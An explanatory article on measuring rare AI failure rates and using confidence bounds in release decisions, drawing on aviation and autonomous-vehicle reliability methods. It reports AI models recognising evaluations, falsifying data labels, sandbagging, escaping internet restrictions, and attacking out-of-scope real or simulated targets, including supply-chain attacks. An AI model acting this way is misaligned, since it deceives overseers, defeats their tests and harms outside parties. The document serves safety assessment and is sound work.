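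The correction would be larger in tests by Apollo Research, which examines models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (two-sided 95% interval 10 to 27). Across Apollo's tests, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. If the 51% applied to this task and awareness always prevented falsification, the rate without awareness would be about 35 in 10,000. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days.

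The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to recognise a test whether or not it would otherwise do harm in it. But a tempting opportunity to do harm may itself reveal that a job is a test. If the database agent recognises only 1% of test jobs, but these include every job in which it would otherwise have deleted data, the measured rate is zero and no correction can recover the true rate. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

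An agent's awareness that it is being tested can raise the measured failure rate as well as lower it. An agent that believes a database is fake may delete tables that it would have left alone in a customer's account. A developer who finds signs of awareness therefore knows that the measured rate may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and similar results on most alignment tests. A model can get similar test results and still fail more often in use. If the share of recognised runs rose from 50% to 75% while the measured failure rate stayed the same, the formula would imply that the true rate had doubled.

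A model might also deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and this would make estimates of dangerous abilities too low. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers told it to. Transformer quotes the company's conclusion that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, first author of the deployment simulation paper, who is very worried that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it dislikes.

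Astra's success under instruction shows that it can sandbag undetected, but not how often it does so unprompted. Williams's remark expresses a concern but gives no measurement. Evaluators could look for sandbagging by comparing a model's results on the same kind of task in tests and in records of ordinary work. A model that consistently does worse in the tests may be holding back, although the test tasks might also be harder or the tools less reliable.

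### The AI Security Institute's July incident

AISI has reported much higher rates of misbehaviour from tests of hacking skill. In July 2026, it ran a security challenge set in a simulated network 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

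Since one run could contain several actions, the table counts runs, not actions.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and material online that later agents found and used. The effective sample size could be much smaller than 122. The combined rate for all seven models also depends on how many runs each received. If AISI had given Mythos 5 half of the runs instead of about a third, that rate would probably have been higher.

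The test conditions were very different from ordinary customer use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. But in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going out of scope. AISI notes that this doesn't explain every case, since some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

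### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI then studied the behaviour in a simulation, testing whether a model would attempt a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. It placed models in difficult security challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced every response from the outside world, so no real system was at risk.

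OpenAI gives two counts in its system card for Astra. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%, interval 9% to 15%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled the internet out, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, interval 0.05% to 1.4%). The change in wording reduced the rate about thirtyfold.

A higher figure comes from a post that AISI published in September. Citing that post, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, but it does not give the number of runs. The earlier 60 of 499 is about 12%, and no whole number out of 499 rounds to 29.2%, so the set-up or the counting rule must have differed.

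If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Astra's interval would then be about 17% to 44%. With around 500 runs, it would be 25% to 33%.

It would be a serious mistake to multiply any of these rates by ordinary use. At 12%, a million runs a day would mean 120,000 attacks. The rate in use is closer to a product of three quantities:

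share of runs in such a situation × attack rate in that situation × chance that the safeguards fail

AISI estimated only the middle quantity. If 1 in 100,000 customer jobs put an agent in a comparable situation and safeguards stopped 95% of the attempts, the 12% rate would become 6 in 100 million jobs, or about one attack every 17 days. Both added figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones.

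The middle quantity might also differ in actual use. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A real customer could have refused. Astra also frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the simulation is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in actual use. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting out of scope, so a model that attacks only when it believes its surroundings are simulated could still attack real systems.

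Even the ranking of two models can change from one test to another. When OpenAI tested whether models stay within their permitted scope on very difficult tasks, Sol exceeded it in about half of cases and Astra in none. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol by a factor of nearly five.

AISI's rates are therefore probably far too high as estimates for ordinary customers in the situation it simulated, but they could be too low for the danger as a whole, because AISI designed the simulation around past incidents. AISI says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open problem.

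### Allowing for the direction of error

For GPT-5.4, nine kinds of misbehaviour had both a challenging-prompt rate and a forecast from simulations. If hard tests tend to overestimate the rate in use and simulations tend to underestimate it, a developer might expect the rate in use to fall between the two. It did for five of the nine. In those five cases, the challenging-prompt rate was between about 70 and 1,500 times the forecast, while the rate in use was at most twice the forecast.

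It is therefore more useful to start from the simulation and allow for an underestimate. Multiplying each GPT-5.4 forecast by 3.6 would have made it at least as high as the actual rate for 19 of the 20 kinds. The exception, calculator hacking, would have needed a factor of 21.

If the database company had obtained its rate of 1 in 10,000 by replaying old customer jobs, the smaller factor would raise the expected number of deletions from 100 a day to 360, and the larger to 2,100. The larger factor may be more relevant because the database agent also works through tools. Neither factor accounts for the sampling error in a rate based on a single observed deletion, and both come from one chat model whose misbehaviour was common enough to count.

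## How have other industries handled failure rates too low to test?

Civil aviation works with failure rates far below what a test could measure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US aviation regulator (FAA), gives the limits and explains how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. The right-hand column shows the rule of three applied to each limit, for a single aircraft flying continuously.

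| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate, roughly | Failure-free hours to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 3,000 (4 months) |
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

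The one-in-a-billion target came from dividing up an overall accident rate. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic ways of failing and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one per billion flight hours for each. The target therefore applies to each way of failing, and the FAA stresses that it is not a goal for the accident rate.

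Besides meeting the required rate, manufacturers must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. If experience suggests that such a failure can happen, they cannot rule it out by calculating a rate of one in a billion.

### Why testing cannot establish such a rate for software

Engineers can record how often aircraft parts wear out, but software fails when an input reaches a mistake in its design. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to measure very low software failure rates. They considered a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second and is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its chance of failing on any one input must then be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that limit, one copy would run for an average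 of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

Extrapolating from a program's improvement as developers fix its faults can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli found this using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the times ranged from tens of thousands of years to 680,000 years.

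Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could make the program.

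They still thought the target was reasonable. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Testing time is less of an obstacle for the database company, because its runs are short and can be done in parallel. Butler and Finelli allow for quick tests. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing to reach their target. But showing that the agent deletes data in fewer than 1 in a billion runs would take 3 billion runs without a deletion, which would cost $300 million at ten cents each.

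*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returns to the pair's earlier argument and notes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. When developers can afford such tests, the main doubts are whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the method of judging the outputs is right. AI developers have the same doubts about their simulators and graders.

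Littlewood and Strigini would emphasise such doubts more if they were rewriting the paper. Suppose an analysis gives a failure rate of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is wrong and the rate is really 1 in 100,000. The average rate is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that the expensive analyses used to authorise such systems are often wrong.

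### Three programs and a vote

Engineers often protect against hardware failures by installing several units. Some have tried the same with software by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The system then fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

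3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is 1 in a million, this is 3 in a trillion per input. At one input a second, the chance of a failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, that chance could be from zero to about 1 in 100.

Testing cannot show that the versions are independent enough. Two particular versions never fail together more often than the system fails, so their joint failure rate is just as hard to measure. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together only about once in 3 billion hours, so the system fails hundreds of times more often than calculated. Yet a 100-year test would have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failures.

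John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption at failure rates high enough to measure. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People working separately from the same specification evidently tend to make mistakes that cause failures on the same inputs. As Butler and Finelli note, an experiment like this can refute independence, but even a result consistent with independence would be little evidence about programs that fail millions of times less often.

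### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Automated driving raises the same problem at a less extreme rate. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

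Measuring an improvement on human drivers takes much longer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, cite RAND's figure of 4.97 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The same hundred cars would need about 227 years to drive that far, and about 43 people would die in the process. Even then, a fleet that is 20% safer would pass the test only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

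How much a fleet's mileage shows about its safety depends on whether one counts deaths or injuries. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) announced that its cars had driven a million miles with nobody behind the wheel, and added that the number meant little without context. The same arithmetic applies to any later total. The table compares deaths with injuries, of which human drivers had about 77 per 100 million miles in 2013.

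| Driverless miles | 95% upper bound on the death rate if nobody dies | Injuries expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 275 times the human rate | 0.8 |
| 10 million | 27 times | 8 |
| 100 million | 2.7 times | 77 |
| 275 million | equal to the human rate | 212 |

Over 100 million miles, a fleet that injures people half as often as human drivers would cause about 39 injuries instead of 77, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The same distance shows little about the death rate, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 34% chance of driving that far without a death.

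The injury rate of driverless cars may not predict their death rate. Human drivers have about 70 injuries for every death, but a driverless car might avoid most minor collisions and still have some rare fault that kills. The national average is also an imperfect comparison, because it covers every kind of road, weather and driver, while a company chooses where its cars operate. If the database company counted deletions that it could restore from a backup, that count might not predict permanent deletions, just as injuries might not predict deaths.

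### Claiming only what one can defend

Engineers seldom rely on test results alone, since they usually have some reason to expect a system to be safe before the test begins. Bayes' rule can combine that prior belief with the results, but after a clean test the answer can depend heavily on the exact shape of the prior, as in the database example. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Zhao and colleagues extended to tests with failures, does not require a full prior. The company states only a belief it can defend, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Among the many priors that fit that belief, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the company's claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

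Let θ be the company's initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the limit it wants to claim, which must be higher than ε. After n clean runs, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It places probability θ on ε, the highest rate at which the company's belief is still true. It places the rest just above b, because an agent that only barely misses the limit is the unacceptable agent most likely to pass the test. The confidence that the rate is at most b is then

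θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose θ is 0.8, ε is 1 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 10,000. An agent with a rate of ε passes 10,000 runs without a failure 90.5% of the time, and one with a rate of b does so 36.8% of the time. The confidence is

(0.8 × 0.905) / (0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.368) ≈ 91%

A clean test would raise the company's confidence from 80% to 91%. It would reach 95% after about 17,300 clean runs, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three, although the two 95% figures mean different things. A company that was only 10% sure beforehand would need about 57,000 clean runs to reach 95%. No number of clean runs would support a limit below 1 in 100,000, because the company has given no reason to expect a lower rate.

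The real test had one deletion, so the company must also state the lowest failure rate it considers possible, say 1 in 10 million. The worst prior puts the 80% at that rate, where a deletion during the test would be very unlikely, so seeing one lowers the company's confidence from 80% to about 1%. To reach 95% without another failure, the company would need about 85,000 runs in total, compared with 47,000 using the Clopper-Pearson bound.

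Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for self-driving cars. Someone who starts out 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Someone who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million. The method can't supply the evidence for that initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by ordinary means. They say that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars is an unsolved problem.

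### Do the substitutes for testing work for AI models?

Aviation engineers arrive at failure rates of one in a billion hours mainly by multiplying larger numbers. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present 1/1,000 of the time and a second part fails once in a million hours. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in a billion hours. Engineers can estimate each number from records of similar parts, although the FAA warns that such records are often imprecise.

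A language model has no parts with known failure rates, and the steps of a run are a poor substitute because their risks depend on one another.

An agent that reads instructions and chooses what to do may be more like a pilot than a mechanical part. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, it asks manufacturers to check that the crew will notice a warning and have time to act on it, and then lets them assume the crew will respond correctly. This assumption is reasonable for trained pilots with a manageable workload, but it would be hard to defend for the database agent, which has already destroyed data under ordinary instructions.

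Redundancy also transfers poorly to AI. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so three copies of the same model would count as one component. Suppose three copies of the database agent vote on every destructive command. If their errors were independent, 100 deletions a day would fall to about 11 a year. But suppose all the risk lies in 1 task in 2,000, and each copy deletes data on those tasks 20% of the time, as the agent did when the company reran the failed task. At least two copies would then vote for deletion on 10.4% of those tasks, and the company would still lose data 52 times a day. Voting removes errors that come from random sampling but does much less about a flaw that all the copies share. The failures of models from different developers would probably overlap less, but Knight and Leveson's result is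 a reason to measure the overlap before relying on such a mix.

For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts *development assurance*. Manufacturers specify what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can yet prove in this way that a machine-learning system has a correct design. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development supports a probability that a program has no faults at all, which is different from showing that its faults are rare. The probability of having no faults is zero for an agent that has already failed once.

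AI developers have more experience in use to draw on than any other substitute for testing. At a million runs a day, the agent would complete 3 billion runs in about eight years, but by then the company would probably have replaced the model many times. The FAA gives credit for service experience with an earlier system only if the new one is closely similar in both design and operating conditions, and a newly trained model may not be. Even if the agent never changed, a period without failures would imply only a 50% chance that an equally long period would also be free of them.

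Forecasting from a trend does not remove this problem. Zhao and colleagues fitted trend models to 51 months of data from Waymo's test cars, which handed control to a human driver 528 times in that period. The models estimated a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next handover. Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. The latest update could have made the cars much more dangerous, and the trend would not show it until the next failure.

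### The case that the methods transfer

Some engineers think this pessimism goes too far. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. He worries that standards will therefore leave it out, and that developers who only follow the standard will miss chances to reduce risk. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, though it also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that they set a fixed numerical limit for all software. The reliability that can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available.

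*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a paper from the industrial safety certifier DNV, addresses the problem more directly for robots, drones and vehicles. DNV uses a statistical model to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, such as the distance and speed at which a car can no longer brake in time. It then tests heavily near that boundary and uses importance sampling to reweight the results, which corrects for the extra tests there. Some tests still come from ordinary conditions, which keeps any one failure from dominating the estimate. If half do, no failure can have a weight above 2. This method gives an upper bound on the failure rate that was tighter than the bound from plain sampling in simulations of cruise control and a small drone. DNV says the bound holds only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed operating conditions are right.

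Whether this works for a language model depends largely on whether similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. A car that brakes safely at 20 metres will usually do so at 21, so each test also gives information about nearby conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software lacks this continuity because its failures come from particular combinations of events. Language models seem closer to software in this respect, since rewording a request can make a harmful reply far more likely, as noted earlier.

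The methods transfer better to the equipment around the model. The database company could keep a separate copy of all customer data that the agent cannot access. If restoring from that copy failed 1 time in 1,000, independently of the agent's mistakes, 100 deletions a day would cause one permanent loss every ten days on average. The company could check the figure of 1 in 1,000 with about 3,000 successful trial restorations, which is far less testing than it would need to show that the agent alone met the same overall rate. The calculation would no longer hold if the agent obtained a password for the backup, because one mistaken run could then destroy both copies.

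## How should a confidence bound enter a release decision?

A company can work backwards from the harm it would accept to the number of test runs it needs. Suppose the database company wants at most a 5% chance that its agent permanently deletes anyone's data in N runs. If the runs are independent, the failure rate must satisfy

(1 − p)^N ≥ 0.95

so Np can be at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. After n clean test runs, the 95% upper bound on p is −ln 0.05/n, or about 3.0/n. That bound is low enough when

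n ≥ N × (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95) ≈ 58N

For one year of use, N is 365 million, so the company needs about 21 billion clean test runs. The earlier calculation for a clean first day required only 19 times as many test runs as runs in use because it averaged over a uniform prior. Here the chance of an incident has to stay below 5% even if the true rate is as high as the upper bound.

The table applies the same method to weaker requirements, at ten cents a run.

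| What the company accepts in a year | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of any deletion | 1 in 7.1 billion | 21 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 50% chance of any deletion | 1 in 527 million | 1.6 billion | $160 million |
| One deletion a month on average | 1 in 30 million | 91 million | $9.1 million |
| One deletion a day on average | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $300,000 |

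The separate backup described earlier, which fails to restore deleted data 1 time in 1,000, reduces the testing needed for the strictest requirement to 21 million clean runs. This agent would almost certainly still fail that test, because even at 1 in 400,000, the low end of its interval, it would delete data about 53 times in 21 million runs.

### Two rules for release

Under a *threshold rule*, the developer fixes the highest failure rate it will accept and releases the agent only if the upper bound is below that rate. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a small test gives a high bound. An outsider can check the result from the number of runs and failures, and nobody has to put a price on lost data.

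The rule also blocks many systems that are safe enough to release. As shown earlier, the smallest possible test, which allows no failures, rejects a system twice as safe as required 78% of the time, one ten times safer than required 26% of the time, and one a hundred times safer 3% of the time. Allowing up to three failures takes 2.6 times as many runs but rejects the system ten times safer than required less than 1% of the time. A developer that can run only the smallest test should therefore expect to hold back some systems that are safe enough to release.

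Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, raise the more basic objection that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, but with better supporting software it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several. A confidence bound computed from the first test would have been valid for that test procedure, but much too low for an attacker with better tools. The objection matters most when someone is trying to make the model cause harm. It matters less for the database agent, whose ordinary customers are not trying to make it delete their records.

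Under an *expected-loss rule*, the company releases the agent if the average benefit of a run exceeds the average harm:

B > L × E[p]

B is the benefit per run, L is the loss per incident, and E[p] is the posterior mean of the failure rate. This rule accounts for the benefit people lose when a useful system is not released. But when the test shows no failures, the result depends on the prior. After 10,000 clean runs, the expected number of deletions is 100 a day under the uniform prior but only 9 under the prior that gives equal weight to each order of magnitude. A developer that wants to release can choose the second prior and defend it with reasonable arguments.

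### When the rules disagree

Suppose each run of the database agent is worth 50 cents and each deletion costs $2,000. The agent breaks even at 2.5 deletions in 10,000 runs, so the company uses that rate as its threshold. In testing, the agent made one deletion in 10,000 runs. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 2 in 10,000, which gives an expected loss of 40 cents a run and an expected net gain of 10 cents. Under the expected-loss rule, the company would release the agent and expect to make $100,000 a day. Under the threshold rule, it would not release the agent, because the upper bound is 4.7 in 10,000, and at that rate the agent would lose about $450,000 a day.

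Both rules use the same count. The posterior gives a 29% chance that the true rate is above break-even. That chance is acceptable under the expected-loss rule because the likely gains outweigh it, but it is unacceptable under the threshold rule however large the gains are.

The two rules can also disagree in the other direction, with the expected-loss rule blocking an agent that the threshold rule would release. Suppose the agent had completed 30,000 runs without a deletion. The upper bound would be 1 in 10,000, well below the threshold. But suppose the company also thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent recognised the tests and will delete data in 3% of real runs. The ordinary confidence bound leaves out this kind of doubt. Including it adds 3 in 10,000 to the expected rate and brings the expected loss to about 67 cents a run, which is enough for the expected-loss rule to block release.

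If an agent failed in 3% of real runs, the company would notice the problem within a few dozen runs and presumably withdraw the agent. Multiplying that rate by a year's use would therefore greatly overstate the loss. When deciding whether to release an agent, the company should consider how soon it could detect and reverse a mistake.

### Irreversible harm and the cost of delay

In the first example, the company could test more before deciding whether to release the agent. Knowing the true rate would be worth about $27 million over a year under the same posterior, because the company could withhold the agent in the 29% of cases where release would lose money. Another 100,000 test runs would cost $10,000 and produce about 20 deletions on average, enough to estimate the rate to within about 22%. Each day of delay costs the expected profit of $100,000, so even a two-week delay would be worthwhile.

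Releasing the agent would provide the same information faster than testing, since the company should expect about 200 deletions on the first day. If the company can fully compensate customers, it makes little difference whether it tests first. But if the records are irreplaceable, testing first matters because the losses then fall on test databases.

The expected-loss rule also assumes that one person's gain can cancel another's loss. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that some expected damage to outsiders from OpenAI's training runs is acceptable if the company can easily pay for it and does, but that this does not extend to potentially unbounded damage. That seems a reasonable limit on the rule. A developer that keeps the revenue and bears only part of the harm will release too early even if it calculates the expected loss correctly.

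Delaying release can also cause harm. If human administrators now delete data in 6 of every 10,000 jobs, withholding the agent means accepting 600 deletions a day, and the agent's upper bound of 4.7 in 10,000 would be evidence for releasing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, allows a different kind of comparison. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

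British safety regulators combine a fixed limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits. They do not normally allow an activity whose risk is above the limit, whatever its benefits. Below the limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, a principle known as *as low as reasonably practicable*. Under this approach, the database company would have a limit on permanent losses and, even below that limit, would have to keep an independent backup, because a backup costs little compared with lost records.

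### Who sets the threshold?

A threshold protects people only if someone sets it before seeing the results. If the database company chose its threshold after the test, it could pass by picking 5 in 10,000 instead of 4 in 10,000.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. All of them belong to the organisation that profits from a release, although the company may ask outside experts for advice.

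In early December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that society should decide how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under their proposals, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed an agreed capability limit. The proposals do not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI also said that its recent pause in training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. This is a reason for a common threshold, since a company that sets a strict one alone loses business to those that do not.

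The proposed limits apply to a model's ability, which OpenAI would measure partly by how well the model predicts text. They would not set an acceptable deletion rate for the database company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that such scores are hard to compare between developers, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

### Releasing in stages

A company can also use the first part of a release as evidence for the next part. Suppose the agent has completed n runs without a failure, and the company allows a further fn runs before reviewing the results. The upper bound on the rate is 3/n, so the expected number of incidents in the next stage is at most

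fn × 3/n = 3f

with 95% confidence. If each stage is clean, the total grows by a factor of 1 + f. Going from 10,000 clean runs to a billion therefore takes

ln(100,000) / ln(1 + f)

stages. When each stage equals the clean runs so far (f = 1), this is 17 stages, each with at most 3 expected incidents. At a tenth of the clean runs so far (f = 0.1), it is about 121 stages, each with at most 0.3. Under a uniform prior, the chance of at least one incident in the next stage is 50% in the first schedule and 9% in the second.

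An agent that fails often would fail in an early stage and never reach the later ones. The sums of the limits, 51 for the first schedule and 36 for the second, are therefore not the numbers of incidents that the schedules permit. The next table gives the expected number of incidents before the agent either reaches a billion runs or stops for good, assuming that the company discovers failures only at the end of a stage and that the first 10,000 runs had no failures.

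| True failure rate | No review before a billion runs | Stages equal to clean runs so far | Stages a tenth of clean runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Both schedules prevent nearly all of the incidents that an unreviewed release would cause. The smaller stages add comparatively little protection. If each review took a week, the 121 reviews would take more than two years, compared with four months for the 17. The smaller stages are worth the delay mainly when a second or third incident would be intolerable. A first incident could still happen under either schedule.

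A schedule works only if the company can stop the agent in time. In OpenAI's training incident of 20 September 2026, according to Mint, a monitor raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. During a delay that long, the database agent, at a million runs a day, would start another 104,000 runs and delete data about ten more times. Its first stage of 10,000 runs would be over in less than 15 minutes, so the company would have to slow down the early stages, and wait longer still if customers take weeks to notice missing records.

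Most agents that start on such a schedule will probably fail at least once before finishing it. Under a uniform prior, an agent with 10,000 clean runs has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching a billion runs without a failure. Even under the prior that favours low rates, the chance is 2%. The company therefore needs a plan for what to do after a failure. If it leaves the agent unchanged, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and the next stage can be at most 0.63n runs to keep the expected number of incidents below 3. If it repairs the agent, the earlier clean runs count only if the repair has not changed the agent's behaviour in other ways.

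A new model raises the same difficulty. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the one for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. At a million runs a day, 75 days without a failure would give an upper bound of 1 in 25 million on the failure rate per run. A company that replaces its agent this often cannot get the upper bound below that figure from use at that volume, unless it can justify applying evidence from one model to the next.

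The main ethical objection is that the test exposes users to harm. If each stage is twice as large as the one before, the risk per run is up to 3 in 10,000 in the first stage and at most 1 in 218 million in the last, about 65,000 times lower. The early customers take the higher risk and make the agent safer for later customers. The company can reduce this unfairness by telling early customers the risk, compensating them and accepting only those with good backups. It could also start by having the agent propose commands that nobody executes, so that mistakes do no harm.

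These precautions weaken the evidence, because careful customers with good backups may give the agent different work than later customers do. They also do not protect anyone who never agreed to take part, such as Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now moves its models through three levels of access: isolated research environments, use by employees, and use by the public. A model must pass a safety review before each move. Employees are better suited than customers to the first practical tests, since they know what they are using and the company can watch them closely. OpenAI monitors all internal use of the models with tools. The company describes the reviews as a judgement about whether the combined protections are sufficient, so a reader cannot tell how many clean runs a model needs before it advances.

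### What do developers' policies require?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first decides what a model could do and then whether its safeguards are good enough. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. The framework requires a measure of each safeguard's effectiveness and a threshold that the safeguard must meet, but the main text gives no values for the thresholds. The framework uses the word "confident" to describe the advisory group's judgement, but gives no percentage for how confident the group must be.

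One provision of OpenAI's framework comes close to a rule for using an upper bound. If a model might be hiding its abilities during tests, OpenAI may use a conservative upper bound on the score the model would have gotten at full ability. The framework does not specify how to calculate this bound.

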